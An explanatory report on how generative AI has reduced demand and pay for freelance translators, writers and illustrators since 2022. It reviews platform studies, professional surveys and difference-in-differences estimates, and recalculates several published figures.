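# How generative AI has changed paid work for translators, freelance writers and artists since 2022

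## How did translators, writers and artists earn their living before 2022, and how is lost work measured?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content on request. Versions good enough for commercial use reached the public in 2022, first the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney and then, on 30 November, the chatbot ChatGPT. Translators, writers and illustrators were exposed early because so many of them are freelancers. They sell single jobs to clients, who can stop buying from one week to the next without dismissing anyone. Since 2022, clients have bought less of this work, and a larger share of what they still buy is correcting machine output.

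It is hard to establish how much work translators, writers and artists have lost, because nobody keeps a register of freelance jobs and the available figures measure different things. Some count advertisements or hires, while others track income or opinions. The estimates also depend on what the three trades looked like just before generative AI tools arrived, since they all measure loss against that period.

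### Three markets in early 2022

Commercial translators worked partly for direct clients and partly for translation agencies, which take orders from clients and pass them on to freelancers. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2022* (2022) gives the fullest European picture, with answers from 745 independent professionals. They got about 45% of their business from direct clients, so more than half came through intermediaries. The survey is a convenient baseline because its fieldwork took place at the very start of 2022, according to the European Commission's *ELIS 2022 Survey* (2022).

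Translators are usually paid by the word. *Freelance Translator Rates* (Walker, Ivins and Lambert, 2024) analyses a survey from February and March 2023, a little late for a baseline but close enough to show how prices work. Members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), a British professional body, charged a median of 7.5 pence a word to agencies and 10 pence to direct clients for general texts. Non-members charged 6.2 and 8 pence. When ITI members billed agencies by the hour, the median was £30, which a translator charging 7.5 pence a word must translate 400 words an hour to match. Effective hourly pay is what a job pays divided by the hours it takes, whatever unit the invoice uses, so it can change a good deal while the word rate stays the same.

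German-speaking countries often count lines instead. The German law on court fees, *JVEG 2021* (2023), sets court translators' pay at €1.80 for every 55 keystrokes (roughly nine English words) of editable electronic text, and more for difficult or illegible texts. Austrian courts paid €1.50 for a line of the same length, according to JUSLINE's *§ 54 GebAG Gebühr für Mühewaltung* (2021). The German law also lets authorities agree lower rates with translators they use often.

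Subtitlers and other audiovisual translators measure their work in minutes of video. Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas (2026), in *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe*, surveyed 1,841 of them in 23 countries between June and September 2022. Of those who answered, 95.5% were freelance and 43.4% never worked directly for a producer or broadcaster. AVTE, the federation of translators' associations that co-ran the survey, estimated in *Audiovisual Translators' Working Conditions* (2023) that a translator had to complete 245 minutes of video a month to cover one adult's basic household costs. It also found that clients mostly set the rate.

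Literary translation was already a sideline for most literary translators. In a US survey covered in Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Surveys Literary Translators on Labor Conditions*, 63.5% of respondents earned less than $10,000 from it in 2021, and 74% held another job.

The translation trade already had problems before generative AI. ELIS Research described "years of continuous price stagnation and erosion" before 2022, and 77% of the freelancers it surveyed named price pressure as a challenge. Freelancers were still hopeful about demand, and the share expecting more work in 2022 exceeded the share expecting less by 26 percentage points.

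Writers sold to a more scattered set of buyers, mainly publishers, businesses and marketing agencies. *On negotiating*, from the London Freelance Branch of the National Union of Journalists (NUJ), explains that print journalists in Britain and Ireland traditionally charge by the thousand words, though some work by the shift. American writers also charged by the word. For 2023, the Editorial Freelancers Association's *Editorial Rates* gave a median range of 20 to 30 cents a word for blog posts and 50 cents to a dollar for journalism, where the client took over the rights.

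Copywriters, who write advertising and other business text, more often quote for a day or a project. The 561 respondents to the survey in ProCopywriters' *How much do copywriters earn in 2022* (2022) charged an average of £387 a day in 2021, up from £342 in 2018, with individual rates from £100 to above £2,000. Some have retainers, a fixed monthly payment for continuing work. Writer's Digest's *The 7 Types of Copywriters* recommends retainers for clients who regularly want advice as well as copy. How writers charge affects how a loss shows up. A writer on a retainer can lose a month's income when one contract is cancelled. Shorter orders can reduce the income of a writer paid by the word by as much, even if the number of jobs stays the same.

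Illustrators earn a fee for each commissioned piece, depending on its size and use. Freelancers' reports collected in NUJ London Freelance Branch's *Rate for the Job* put the *Guardian*'s 2025 fees at about £282 for a quarter page, £384 for a half page and £487 for a full page. Such a fee normally buys a licence, which is permission to use the picture in a stated way, while the artist keeps the copyright. In the union branch's general advice to freelancers, the basic licence covers one printed edition, and use on a website, use in an archive or resale to another publication each costs extra. When the publisher resells the picture, the freelancer traditionally gets half. By the 2020s the custom of charging separately for each use was weakening, and some publications assumed that the fee included their own web edition. Still, an illustrator who loses a commission also loses any later licence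 fees from it, and a count of new commissions leaves those out.

### Freelance platforms

Much of the statistical evidence comes from freelance platforms, which are a small part of these markets. On these websites, such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com, clients hire freelancers for single jobs. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) describes how hiring works on Upwork. A client posts a job, specifying the task, its category, the skills required and the timeline. Freelancers send proposals or respond to an invitation from the client, who then hires one of them or nobody. On Fiverr, freelancers mostly list packaged services at a set price, and clients choose from the list.

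Economists like platforms because each of these steps leaves a dated record and because clients can change their minds quickly, so an effect that would take years to appear in salaried employment may appear within months. But the roughly 80,000 freelancers in Hui and colleagues' sample started a job only once every two or three months on average and earned around $200 a month. Few of them can have lived on Upwork income alone, and a finding about them does not automatically apply to a translator who works regularly for six agencies.

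### When the tools arrived

Machine translation was already changing translators' work before 2022. In late 2016 Google began moving its free translation service to neural networks, which process a whole sentence at once, while older systems had stitched together phrases from past translations. This made the output much more fluent. Agencies increasingly ordered post-editing (MTPE in the trade), in which a translator corrects a machine's translation instead of translating from the original text. By early 2022 more than 70% of the freelancers who answered ELIS Research used machine translation at least occasionally, and it was used in about 23% of their projects. A comparison of translators before and after ChatGPT therefore measures only what the newer models added to a change that had begun six years earlier.

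Illustrators had no such early experience. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Midjourney opened to the public in July. OpenAI kept a waiting list until late September, so many clients could not use DALL-E 2 for months. Hui and colleagues measure the effect from April, so they include some months in which little could have happened. This probably makes the effect they find smaller.

ChatGPT was different because anyone could try it for free on the first day. A client who wanted a text tidied up could paste it in and judge the result at once. Later models let clients do more without hiring anyone. GPT-4, released in March 2023, handled longer and more demanding texts. In October 2023 OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT, so a client could ask for a picture and request changes in the same conversation. From March 2025 ChatGPT could also rework an uploaded image and produce readable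 lettering, which let clients make posters and simple advertisements.

### What each count catches

Job posts measure demand at its earliest point, when a client starts looking for a person to write something. But not every post leads to a hire, and a post for a slogan counts the same as a post for a book. Clients who go back to a freelancer they already know may not post at all.

Contracts are a closer measure of work sold, and earnings are closer still because they combine the number of jobs with their price. But Hui and colleagues could see only what people earned on Upwork, so they couldn't distinguish a writer who left for better-paid private clients from one who left for a warehouse job. Their data also came from profiles that were live in April 2023, which excluded accounts closed earlier. If the writers who lost the most were also the most likely to close their accounts, the study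 understates the losses. Records of hours were incomplete and covered only jobs billed by the hour, so the study couldn't measure effective hourly pay.

Official employment statistics fit these trades badly, despite their large samples and fixed definitions. Payroll counts leave out the self-employed, which would exclude nearly all of the audiovisual translators described above. Household surveys include the self-employed, but they usually sort people by their main job, and most American literary translators have another one. They also still count a freelance translator as employed when their orders have halved.

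Surveys by professional bodies are often the only source on work outside the platforms. Respondents to nearly all of these surveys are self-selected, so they may differ from the profession as a whole. Suppose 300 of 1,000 translators have lost work to AI. If 40% of those 300 answer a questionnaire about AI, but only 20% of the other 700 do, the organisers receive 120 responses reporting a loss and 140 reporting none. The published figure would be 46%, although the true figure is 30%. Surveys can also understate losses, because people who have already left the profession are no longer on the mailing list.

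ELIS Research acknowledges that 81% of its freelance respondents belonged to a national association, and that this figure is biased because the associations themselves run the survey. Walker and colleagues partly corrected for bias in their survey, which the ITI emailed to its members and 23.3% completed. Affiliate members made up 23.5% of the institute but only 16.1% of respondents, so the analysis gave each affiliate's answers extra weight. Walker and colleagues then treat the result as a random sample, which seems too generous, since weighting by membership grade doesn't correct for differences within each grade, such as busy translators ignoring the email. AVTE concludes that its results hold for the whole market because most of its respondents did not belong to an audiovisual translators' association. But those non-members also chose to answer a survey about working conditions, so they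 may not represent non-members in general.

Results from different surveys are also hard to compare. In *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I*, Lesznyák (2026) cites a 2014 industry survey in which about 39% of respondents used machine translation, and the 2023 European survey, which put its use at just over 30% of professional translation business. Lesznyák rightly warns against comparing these figures directly, because the samples differ. A direct comparison would suggest that the use of machine translation fell during the decade in which the technology improved fastest.

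### AI exposure and the comparison group

To decide which occupations to study for lost work, researchers commonly use AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. They break the occupation into tasks, have human experts or a language model rate each task, and combine the ratings. Writing scores near the top, which is one reason Hui and colleagues give for treating writers as the affected group.

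A high exposure score is not evidence that anyone has lost work. In their review of the field, *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) object that these scores rate what is technically feasible and ignore the economic, legal and social conditions that determine whether anyone adopts it. In court translation, for example, Austrian law sets a separate fee of €4 for certifying that a translation matches its original, and a client cannot get that certificate from a chatbot, however good the translation.

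Once the affected group is fixed, the standard method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in that group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. Suppose that on a hypothetical platform, writing posts fall from 1,000 a month to 700 after ChatGPT appears, a drop of 30%. Over the same months, posts for less exposed work fall from 1,000 to 900, perhaps because interest rates have gone up and clients everywhere are spending less. If writing posts had followed the comparison group, they would also have fallen to 900. The actual figure of 700 is about 22% lower than that, so the relative fall is about 22%.

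(Some authors subtract the percentages and report 20 percentage points. Others work in logarithms and print a coefficient of −0.25, which converts back to the same 22%. Part of the disagreement between published figures is no more than this.)

The calculation assumes that the two kinds of post would have risen and fallen together without ChatGPT, which no one can check directly. Researchers look at whether they did so in the months before its release. This helps, but it can't rule out, for instance, that demand for web content had risen during the pandemic and would have fallen anyway.

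Even if the assumption holds, the 22% is not the total loss. Writers on this platform have 300 fewer posts to apply for, and the method attributes 100 of those to the general downturn. AI may have caused some of that 100 too, because it affects almost all online work to some degree. If AI caused half of the comparison group's fall, both groups would have stood at 950 without it, and the true loss in writing would be 250 posts out of 950, or 26%. The method can also overstate the loss, because clients who save money on writing may spend it on jobs in the comparison group, which makes the fall in writing look larger by comparison. The figure also covers only posts on one website. It leaves out lower fees on the 700 jobs that remain, and the agency orders and magazine commissions that never passed through a platform.

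## How far did demand for writing, translation and design fall on freelance platforms?

In the first eight or nine months after ChatGPT's release, clients on large freelance platforms posted roughly 20 to 30% fewer writing jobs than they would have if demand for writing had followed demand for work less exposed to AI. By the same measure, posts for translation between Western European languages fell by about 23%, and posts for graphic design by about 18%. These early results come from data that end in 2023. Demand for writing on Upwork has since fallen much further, but demand for graphic design there fell very little between 2025 and 2026.

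Published estimates of the fall in demand during the early period range from 2% to 59%. Most of the difference comes from what each team of researchers counted and what they compared it with.

### Writing

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) studied fixed-price job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed global platform. They used an algorithm to group the posts by the skills that clients tended to request together, then focused on eight of these groups, with about 1.2 million posts in total. They expected ChatGPT to affect writing, engineering, and software and web development. They compared these with data entry, audio services and video services, where the work is more manual and AI exposure scores are lower.

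Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the exposed work had fallen by 21% relative to the comparison group. This is still the main result in the version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* published in *Management Science* in 2025. The figure averages a 30% fall in posts for writing, a 21% fall for software and web development, and a 10% fall for engineering.

The estimated fall in demand for writing depends on the comparison group. In their working paper, Demirci and colleagues measured the logarithm of the number of job posts per country and week. For writing, it averaged 2.23 before ChatGPT and 1.74 afterwards, a drop of 0.49, or about 39% fewer posts. Over the same period, it dropped by 0.24 (21%) for data entry and by 0.07 (7%) each for audio and video, so the average drop in the comparison group was about 0.13. Subtracting that from 0.49 leaves 0.36, or 30%, which is the published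 estimate for writing. The estimate would have been 22% with only data entry as the comparison and 34% with only video. Data entry was a questionable choice because a chatbot can also tidy a list or turn a page of text into a table. If clients were already using ChatGPT for such tasks in 2023, the 30% estimate is too low.

In *How is AI affecting freelance jobs?*, Zhu (2024), one of the three economists, describes ghostwriters in Kenya who had supported their families by writing essays for students in the United States. Within a few months of ChatGPT's launch, the students were using it instead. Platforms count a lot of work like this as "writing", though it has little in common with journalism or books, so a single figure for the whole category hides large differences.

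In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) looked for those differences in more than 3 million posts from an unnamed US-based platform, dated from January 2021 to September 2023. They sorted the posts by skill into 116 clusters, labelled each cluster with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and corrected the labels by hand. They called a cluster substitutable if they judged that a client with no expertise could use a language model to get a result about as good as a freelancer's. There were 12 of these, nearly all of them writing or translation. They called another 59 complementary, because they judged that the job still needed an expert but a model could at least halve the time it took. The remaining 45, where they thought a model would help little, served as the comparison group.

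Posts in the substitutable clusters fell by 24% relative to the comparison group. The fall was concentrated in short jobs, with posts falling by 25% where clients expected the work to take three weeks or less. For longer jobs, the estimates range from 6 to 13%, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The differences between clusters are larger still. Posts for company "About Us" pages fell by 59% and posts for property descriptions and other real estate writing by 52%. Posts for blog writing, the largest of the affected clusters, fell by 20%. Editing, fiction and scripts for explainer videos showed no significant fall. This ranking is plausible, because an "About Us" page is short and much like any other, and the client already knows all the facts that go into it.

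The exact percentages are less reliable. Some clusters were already growing or shrinking before ChatGPT appeared, and when researchers estimate 71 separate effects, the largest are usually partly due to chance. Teutloff and colleagues point out both problems and advise readers to look mainly at the top and bottom of the ranking. This helps distinguish clusters that gained from those that lost, but chance also exaggerates the estimates most at the top and bottom, so the true fall for "About Us" pages was probably smaller than 59%.

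The paper's figure for the absolute decline also needs correcting. Posts in the comparison group rose by 17% after ChatGPT's release, and the paper subtracts this from 24% to conclude that substitutable posts fell by 7%. But the 24% decline is relative to the level substitutable posts would have reached if they had also grown by 17%. They therefore ended up at 1.17 × 0.76, or 0.89 of their original number, a fall of about 11%.

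Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, give a third estimate, based on 1.6 million posts from September 2021 to August 2023. They removed all work involving images and divided the rest into 1,082 small submarkets. Submarkets with AI exposure above the median for all occupations formed the affected group. This was a low bar, and 917 of the submarkets cleared it, including many in programming. Posts in the affected group fell by 20% relative to the others. (The paper prints 22.1%, which is the logarithmic coefficient before conversion.)

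That is very close to the 21% that Demirci and colleagues found, but the agreement may not mean much, because the two teams may well have studied the same website. Neither names its platform, and over almost the same two years one counted 2,712 different skill tags and the other 2,719.

### Translation

The platform studies provide much less evidence on translation. Demirci and colleagues left it out because Google Translate and similar tools had already changed demand for it, and Liu and colleagues do not report it separately in their main results. The best early evidence comes from Teutloff and colleagues, who found that translation posts for Western European languages fell by 23% relative to unaffected work. Posts for less common languages, such as Arabic and Hebrew, fell less.

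*How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, a press release from the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute where one of the journal article's authors works, gives different figures: 30% for Western languages, about 20% for other languages and 50% for "About Us" pages. The journal article's figures are better to use.

Teutloff and colleagues suggest that demand fell more for Western European languages because language models handle them better. That may be right, but one of their results does not fit neatly. Demand did not fall significantly for a cluster of Spanish translation and localisation (adapting a text to the habits of a particular country), although Spanish was among the languages ChatGPT handled best from the start. Perhaps the localisation work kept demand up, or the cluster was too small to measure well.

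### Design and illustration

For images, Demirci and colleagues compared job posts before and after the arrival of DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, using the same comparison group of data entry, audio and video work. Posts for image work fell by 17% relative to that group, with graphic design down 18% and 3D modelling down 16%.

This estimate is less settled than the one for writing. The article by Zhu, published in the same month as the working paper, used an earlier and larger sample of about 1.7 million posts and reported a fall of 13%. The estimates for writing and coding hardly differ between the two versions. The four-point gap between two analyses of the same platform is a reasonable indication of how much the choice of sample and method affects this estimate.

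Teutloff and colleagues counted most graphic design as unaffected because they considered only what the original, text-only ChatGPT could do. When they removed design from the comparison group, their results for writing and translation stayed almost the same. This supports the text results but provides little evidence about demand for design, because a few design clusters among 45 could have shrunk without changing the average much.

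### What individual freelancers lost

Hui and colleagues tracked individual freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023, whereas the other teams counted job posts. They compared freelancers who offered writing, proofreading or copy-editing with freelancers in less exposed occupations, and left out the roughly 15% who worked in more than one occupation. After ChatGPT's release, the writers started 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. After the image generators appeared, freelancers in design, image editing and art started 2.1% fewer jobs and also earned 5.2% less. Good ratings and a long record on the platform did not protect freelancers from these losses, and top freelancers may have lost more than others.

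Hui and colleagues checked their results by matching affected freelancers with unaffected ones who had similar earnings, education and hourly rates, and by comparing affected freelancers with themselves a year earlier to rule out seasonal patterns. The losses in these checks were usually as large as in the main analysis, or larger.

However, the 2% figure is misleading. In most months, most of these freelancers started no jobs. Economists often use logarithms, but zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers and equals zero at zero. When most of the data are zeros, a fall of 0.02 on this scale doesn't correspond to 2% fewer jobs.

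The study's own breakdown gives a better idea of the loss. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 10% of its previous level. Writers who did find work started about 4.7% fewer jobs. If 90% as many writers find work and each gets 95.3% as many jobs, the total is about 86% of what it was, so the average writer lost roughly 14% of their jobs. That is seven times the published figure and much closer to the fall in job posts. The same calculation would put the loss of earnings near 15%, but the estimate for the earnings of working freelancers is too imprecise to rely on.

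*Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary that the three economists published with Brookings for a general audience, says that the declines in employment and pay kept growing through the period they studied. They expected the trend to continue and perhaps speed up.

Liu and colleagues can connect the two kinds of evidence because their data include freelancers' bids and completed contracts as well as job posts. Posts in the affected submarkets fell by 20% and bids by 15% (converted from logarithms). Some freelancers had left or cut back, but supply fell less than demand, so each remaining job attracted about 15% more bids. Teutloff and colleagues also found about 22% more applicants for each substitutable job.

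The total value of completed contracts fell by about 27%, more than the number of posts did. Liu and colleagues put the loss at about $10 million a year across the affected submarkets, but they used the unconverted coefficient, and the converted one gives about $8 million. Contract value is the closest measure of lost sales in the early studies. Many of the submarkets were tiny and some probably had months with no sales, so the 27% is uncertain for the same reason as the 2% above.

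### Why 2%, 21% and 50% can all be right

| Study | Platform and period | Outcome | Comparison group | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, January 2022 to April 2023 | Jobs and earnings per freelancer | Freelancers in less exposed occupations | Writing: jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% as published (jobs about −14% when recalculated). Images: −2.1% and −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Unnamed, July 2021 to July 2023 | Job posts | Data entry, audio and video | Writing and coding −21% (writing alone −30%). Images −17% |
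| Teutloff and colleagues | Unnamed, January 2021 to September 2023 | Job posts | 45 clusters of little-affected work | All substitutable work −24%. "About Us" pages −59%, blogs −20%, Western European languages −23% |
| Liu and colleagues | Unnamed, September 2021 to August 2023 | Posts, bids and contract value | Submarkets with lower AI exposure | Posts −20%, bids −15%, contract value −27% |

Once the 2% has become 14%, the remaining gap between the fall in jobs and the fall in posts is not surprising. In Demirci and colleagues' data, as few as a quarter of posts ended with the client choosing a freelancer. If the clients who stopped posting were mostly people who used to post without hiring anyone, posts would fall faster than jobs.

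Studies that follow only the freelancers who stay on a platform can also understate the fall in demand. Suppose 500 writers share 1,000 jobs a month, two each. If the number of jobs falls by 20% to 800 and 15% of the writers leave, the remaining 425 get nearly 1.9 jobs each. A study of those 425 would report a fall of only 6%, although the number of jobs fell by 20%. Hui and colleagues' data leave out closed accounts, so their results could understate the fall in this way.

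Their data also covered only five months after ChatGPT's release, while the other teams had eight or nine. Liu and colleagues tracked the affected submarkets without a comparison group and found that posts dropped by about 10% at once and then by roughly another 5% each month, compared with the earlier trend. On that path, the average loss would be about 18% over the first five months and about 26% over nine, so studies of the same market and cause could reach different estimates only because their data ended at different times.

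Similar losses relative to a comparison group can mean different falls in the total number of posts. On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, writing posts fell by 30% relative to the comparison group. On the one that Teutloff and colleagues studied, posts for substitutable work fell by 24% relative to theirs. But comparison posts fell by about 12% on the first platform and rose by 17% on the second. In total, writing posts on the first platform therefore fell by about 39%, while posts for substitutable work on the second fell by only 11%. Difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison group's trend by design, but freelancers are affected by the total change in posts.

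The largest falls, of 50% or more, were in narrow kinds of work. Teutloff and colleagues found a 59% fall for "About Us" pages but an average fall of 24% in the same data. Broad categories show smaller falls because they combine company profiles with editing and fiction, for which demand barely changed. For writing as a whole, the best-supported estimate is a relative fall in job posts of 20 to 30% by mid-2023.

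### From 2023 to 2026

The early studies end a few months after GPT-4's release, when many businesses had not yet tried a chatbot. Later evidence covers a longer period but shows cause and effect less clearly, and less of it separates writing from other work.

Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, analysed 1.8 million posts on Freelancer.com up to April 2024. (They are not the Zhu and Hui of the studies above.) They fitted a straight line to the daily number of posts after ChatGPT's release and found that the number not mentioning generative AI fell by 1.18 each day. That adds up to about 600 fewer posts a day after nearly 17 months, or 28% of the starting level. AI-related posts, which made up 1.7% of the total, rose by only about 15 a day over the whole period. They replaced about one in forty of the lost posts, although their budgets were higher.

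Zhu and colleagues also report that ChatGPT's release added about 750 AI-related posts a day, which cannot be right because the site averaged only 29 such posts a day. Their difference-in-differences calculation uses ordinary posts as the comparison group, so a fall in ordinary posts counts as a rise in AI-related ones, and this accounts for nearly all of the 750. Few clients on this site were asking specifically for human work. A keyword search of 960,000 posts made after ChatGPT's release found only 135 that told freelancers not to use AI.

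*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks business spending through the third quarter of 2025, using payments handled by Ramp, the expense management company where Stevens works. It covers firms that bought work through Upwork, Fiverr or similar sites in both of the first two quarters of 2022. The share of these firms' spending that went to freelance platforms fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used the platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them in the same quarter of 2025.

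Some of this decline would have happened without generative AI. Many firms hire a freelancer for one project and never come back, so any group of firms chosen because they were buying in 2022 will buy less three years later. The sample also leaves out firms that started using platforms after 2022. A fair test would follow a similar group of buyers from, say, 2017 to 2020 to see how many stopped. Stevens has no such comparison group, and his data do not separate writing from programming or consulting.

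Job posts for writing fell within months of ChatGPT's release, but the firms' total spending on freelance platforms began to shrink only in the third quarter of 2024, more than a year and a half after the release. Two likely reasons for the delay are that the first jobs to disappear were small and that spending on software and other expensive work held up for longer.

The most recent evidence comes from the companies themselves. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, November 2026) compares how people use ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. Content writing, which includes blog posts, articles and scripts, made up 14.5% of sampled ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026, but only 1.3% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026.

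Chin and colleagues report that content-writing posts on Upwork fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall from early 2023 to early 2025. Their wording implies that total posts also fell, so the growth in demand that Teutloff and colleagues saw in 2023 did not last, at least on Upwork. Chin and colleagues do not give the number of posts in either period, but they say that content writing's share of ChatGPT use in early 2025 was about three times its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. This suggests that content writing made up around 5% of Upwork posts in early 2023. Its share was 1.84% by early 2025 and 1.27% a year later. The comparison starts after ChatGPT's release, so it omits the losses of the first few months.

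These numbers are consistent with several of the early findings. Writing is still among the hardest-hit kinds of work, and its decline has continued for more than three years. Demirci and colleagues chose video as an example of less exposed work, and video and animation kept growing relative to the rest of the platform, from 8.60% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2025 to 9.98% a year later. Data entry, which they also chose, looks like a worse example, because data entry and transcription lost more than a fifth of their share in that year. That loss supports the suspicion that the early estimates for writing were, if anything, too low.

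Graphic, editorial and presentation design slipped only from 10.61% to 10.47% of posts, and art and illustration from 1.24% to 1.10%. These are changes in share over a single year, so they cannot confirm or refute the 17% fall of 2022 and 2023. They do show that design lost share far more slowly than content writing, even after image generators had improved a great deal. Translation is not among the 15 categories with the largest gains or the 15 with the largest losses, but it is a small category, so it could have fallen steeply with little change in percentage points of all posts.

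Chin and colleagues also tested whether the pattern extends beyond writing. For each of 63 categories of work, they divided its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. If clients are replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, categories with a high ratio should have lost share on Upwork and those with a low ratio should have gained it. This was true of 43 categories. Of the other 20, six gained share despite a high ratio and 14 lost share despite a low one.

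If ChatGPT had nothing to do with the changes, about half of the categories would have fitted by chance, so 43 out of 63 is fairly strong evidence of a connection. The method is also slightly biased against finding one, because the early-2023 share appears in both calculations. A category that had an unusually weak start to 2023 will seem both to have heavy ChatGPT use and to grow afterwards, which is the opposite of substitution. But the comparison is purely descriptive, with no unaffected group to show what would have happened to these categories without ChatGPT.

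Chin and colleagues emphasise the 20 exceptions and conclude that there is "not a simple substitution pattern". That reading is defensible, but two thirds of the categories do fit the simple pattern. All six authors work for OpenAI or Upwork, and the emphasis suits both companies. OpenAI sells the product that may be replacing freelancers, and Upwork earns its money from freelance jobs, so both gain if clients and freelancers believe that AI and freelance work grow together. The numbers shouldn't be dismissed for this reason, and those on content writing are unfavourable to both companies. But the number of posts in each category is needed to show whether the categories that appear to be growing gained work or only shrank more slowly than the rest.

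The most encouraging figures in the publication are for AI-related posts, which ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving AI output. Their fixed-price budgets were 52% higher than those of other posts in the same category and month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Multiplying the rate by the hours gives about 43% more money per contract, so nearly all of the difference comes from bigger projects rather than higher hourly pay.

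These percentages compare two kinds of post from the same period, so they do not show that budgets rose by 52%, or that a writer who learns to use AI will earn more. Writers may also find it difficult to move into AI-related work, because between 2023 and 2025 these posts shifted towards video production, social media campaigns and marketing automation, and the share for AI-generated written content fell.

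## Did pay fall too, and did skill or experience protect freelancers?

Freelancers in the trades most exposed to AI earned less after 2022, but most of the evidence does not separate the number of jobs from the price of each one. There is less direct evidence on prices, and it comes mainly from Upwork's own figures and interviews. Skill and experience gave only partial protection. In exposed trades on Upwork, freelancers with strong profiles seem to have lost some of their advantage over others, and some work moved to cheaper freelancers. But on Freelancer.com, a good reputation became more valuable.

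### Why AI could make freelancers interchangeable

Suppose a company needs a brochure. An experienced copywriter charges $100 for a text worth $250 to the company, and a beginner charges $40 for one worth $150. The company gains $150 by hiring the experienced writer and $110 by hiring the beginner, so it chooses the experienced writer. Then both writers start using a language model. The experienced writer's text improves a little, to $260, and the beginner's improves a lot, to $220. The company now gains $160 from the experienced writer and $180 from the beginner, so it chooses the beginner, even though the experienced writer's text is still better.

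Economists call this the commoditisation of labour, because clients start to buy work mainly on price, as they would flour or copper. The idea rests on experiments in which AI improved the output of weaker workers more than stronger ones. It may not hold everywhere, since a client may need an expert to catch the model's mistakes. Early studies of freelance platforms found mixed results. Hui and colleagues found that top freelancers may have lost more than others, while Teutloff and colleagues found falling demand for novices in work where they expected AI to help experts.

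### Who still got hired on Upwork

The largest test so far is *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* by Siddiq and Zhang (2026), who collected every searchable profile on Upwork, about 202,000, in March 2026. They kept the 49,610 freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a type of work. These freelancers completed 2.26 million contracts between the start of 2021 and early 2026, but the contracts were very unevenly distributed. Counting every quarter studied for every freelancer, more than half passed without the freelancer getting a contract.

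Siddiq and Zhang divided what a client can see into four parts:

- self-presentation, which covers the freelancer's title, description and listed skills
- credentials, which cover education, past employment and portfolio
- reputation, which covers earlier contracts, ratings and badges on Upwork
- price, meaning the posted hourly rate

They used a language model to turn the text into lists of numbers, so that profiles with similar meanings got similar numbers. For each quarter, they then fitted a statistical model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get. To divide the prediction among the four parts, they fitted the model with all 16 possible combinations of parts and averaged how much adding each part changed the prediction, a measure called a Shapley value. Finally, they used a difference-in-differences comparison to measure how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's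 release in more exposed types of work relative to less exposed ones. Translation had the highest exposure score.

| Change in the most exposed work, relative to unexposed work | Since ChatGPT's release | Last four quarters, to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of self-presentation, credentials and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
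| Contracts of freelancers with strong profiles, relative to those with weak ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Contracts of more expensive freelancers, relative to cheaper ones | −3.2% (not distinguishable from zero) | −7.9% |

Siddiq and Zhang conclude that skills, credentials and reputation became less important and price became more important. *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*, a summary in their business school's UCLA Anderson Review, describes the profile measures as "about 7.8% less important in predicting who got hired".

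That probably reads too much into the 7.8%. The four contributions always add up to the predicted number of contracts, so when contracts in exposed work fall by 7.0%, the contributions together have to fall by about as much. A profile also shows which trade a freelancer is in. If clients hire fewer translators, the word "translator" in a title, a degree in translation and a history of translation contracts will all start to predict fewer contracts, even if clients choose among translators as they did before. This would also explain why the fall is spread so evenly across self-presentation (2.8%), credentials (2.4%) and reputation (2.9%).

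Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the total follows from the fall in demand, and they put more weight on price's increased contribution. But that result is ambiguous too. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with higher rates got more contracts. If that advantage shrank across the whole platform, the model would mark down freelancers with low rates less than before, and price would appear to contribute more in any trade with below-average rates.

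The comparisons in the last two rows of the table are therefore better evidence of interchangeability. Siddiq and Zhang split the freelancers into halves, first by how many contracts the model had attributed to their profiles before ChatGPT, and then by posted rate. In both comparisons the top half lost ground in exposed work, and it lost more in the final year than before. The shift towards cheaper freelancers is the stronger evidence, because work would have moved the other way if clients had simply started using a high price as a sign of quality.

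Neither comparison is conclusive. As a check, Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 types of work 2,000 times and repeated the analysis. Even for the final year, about 12% of the shuffles produced a price effect at least as large as the real one, and about 17% did so for profiles. Only 0.5% produced both effects in the same direction as the real results. This is stronger evidence, but the 0.5% isn't comparable with the usual 5% threshold for a single test, because two results occur together less often than either occurs alone.

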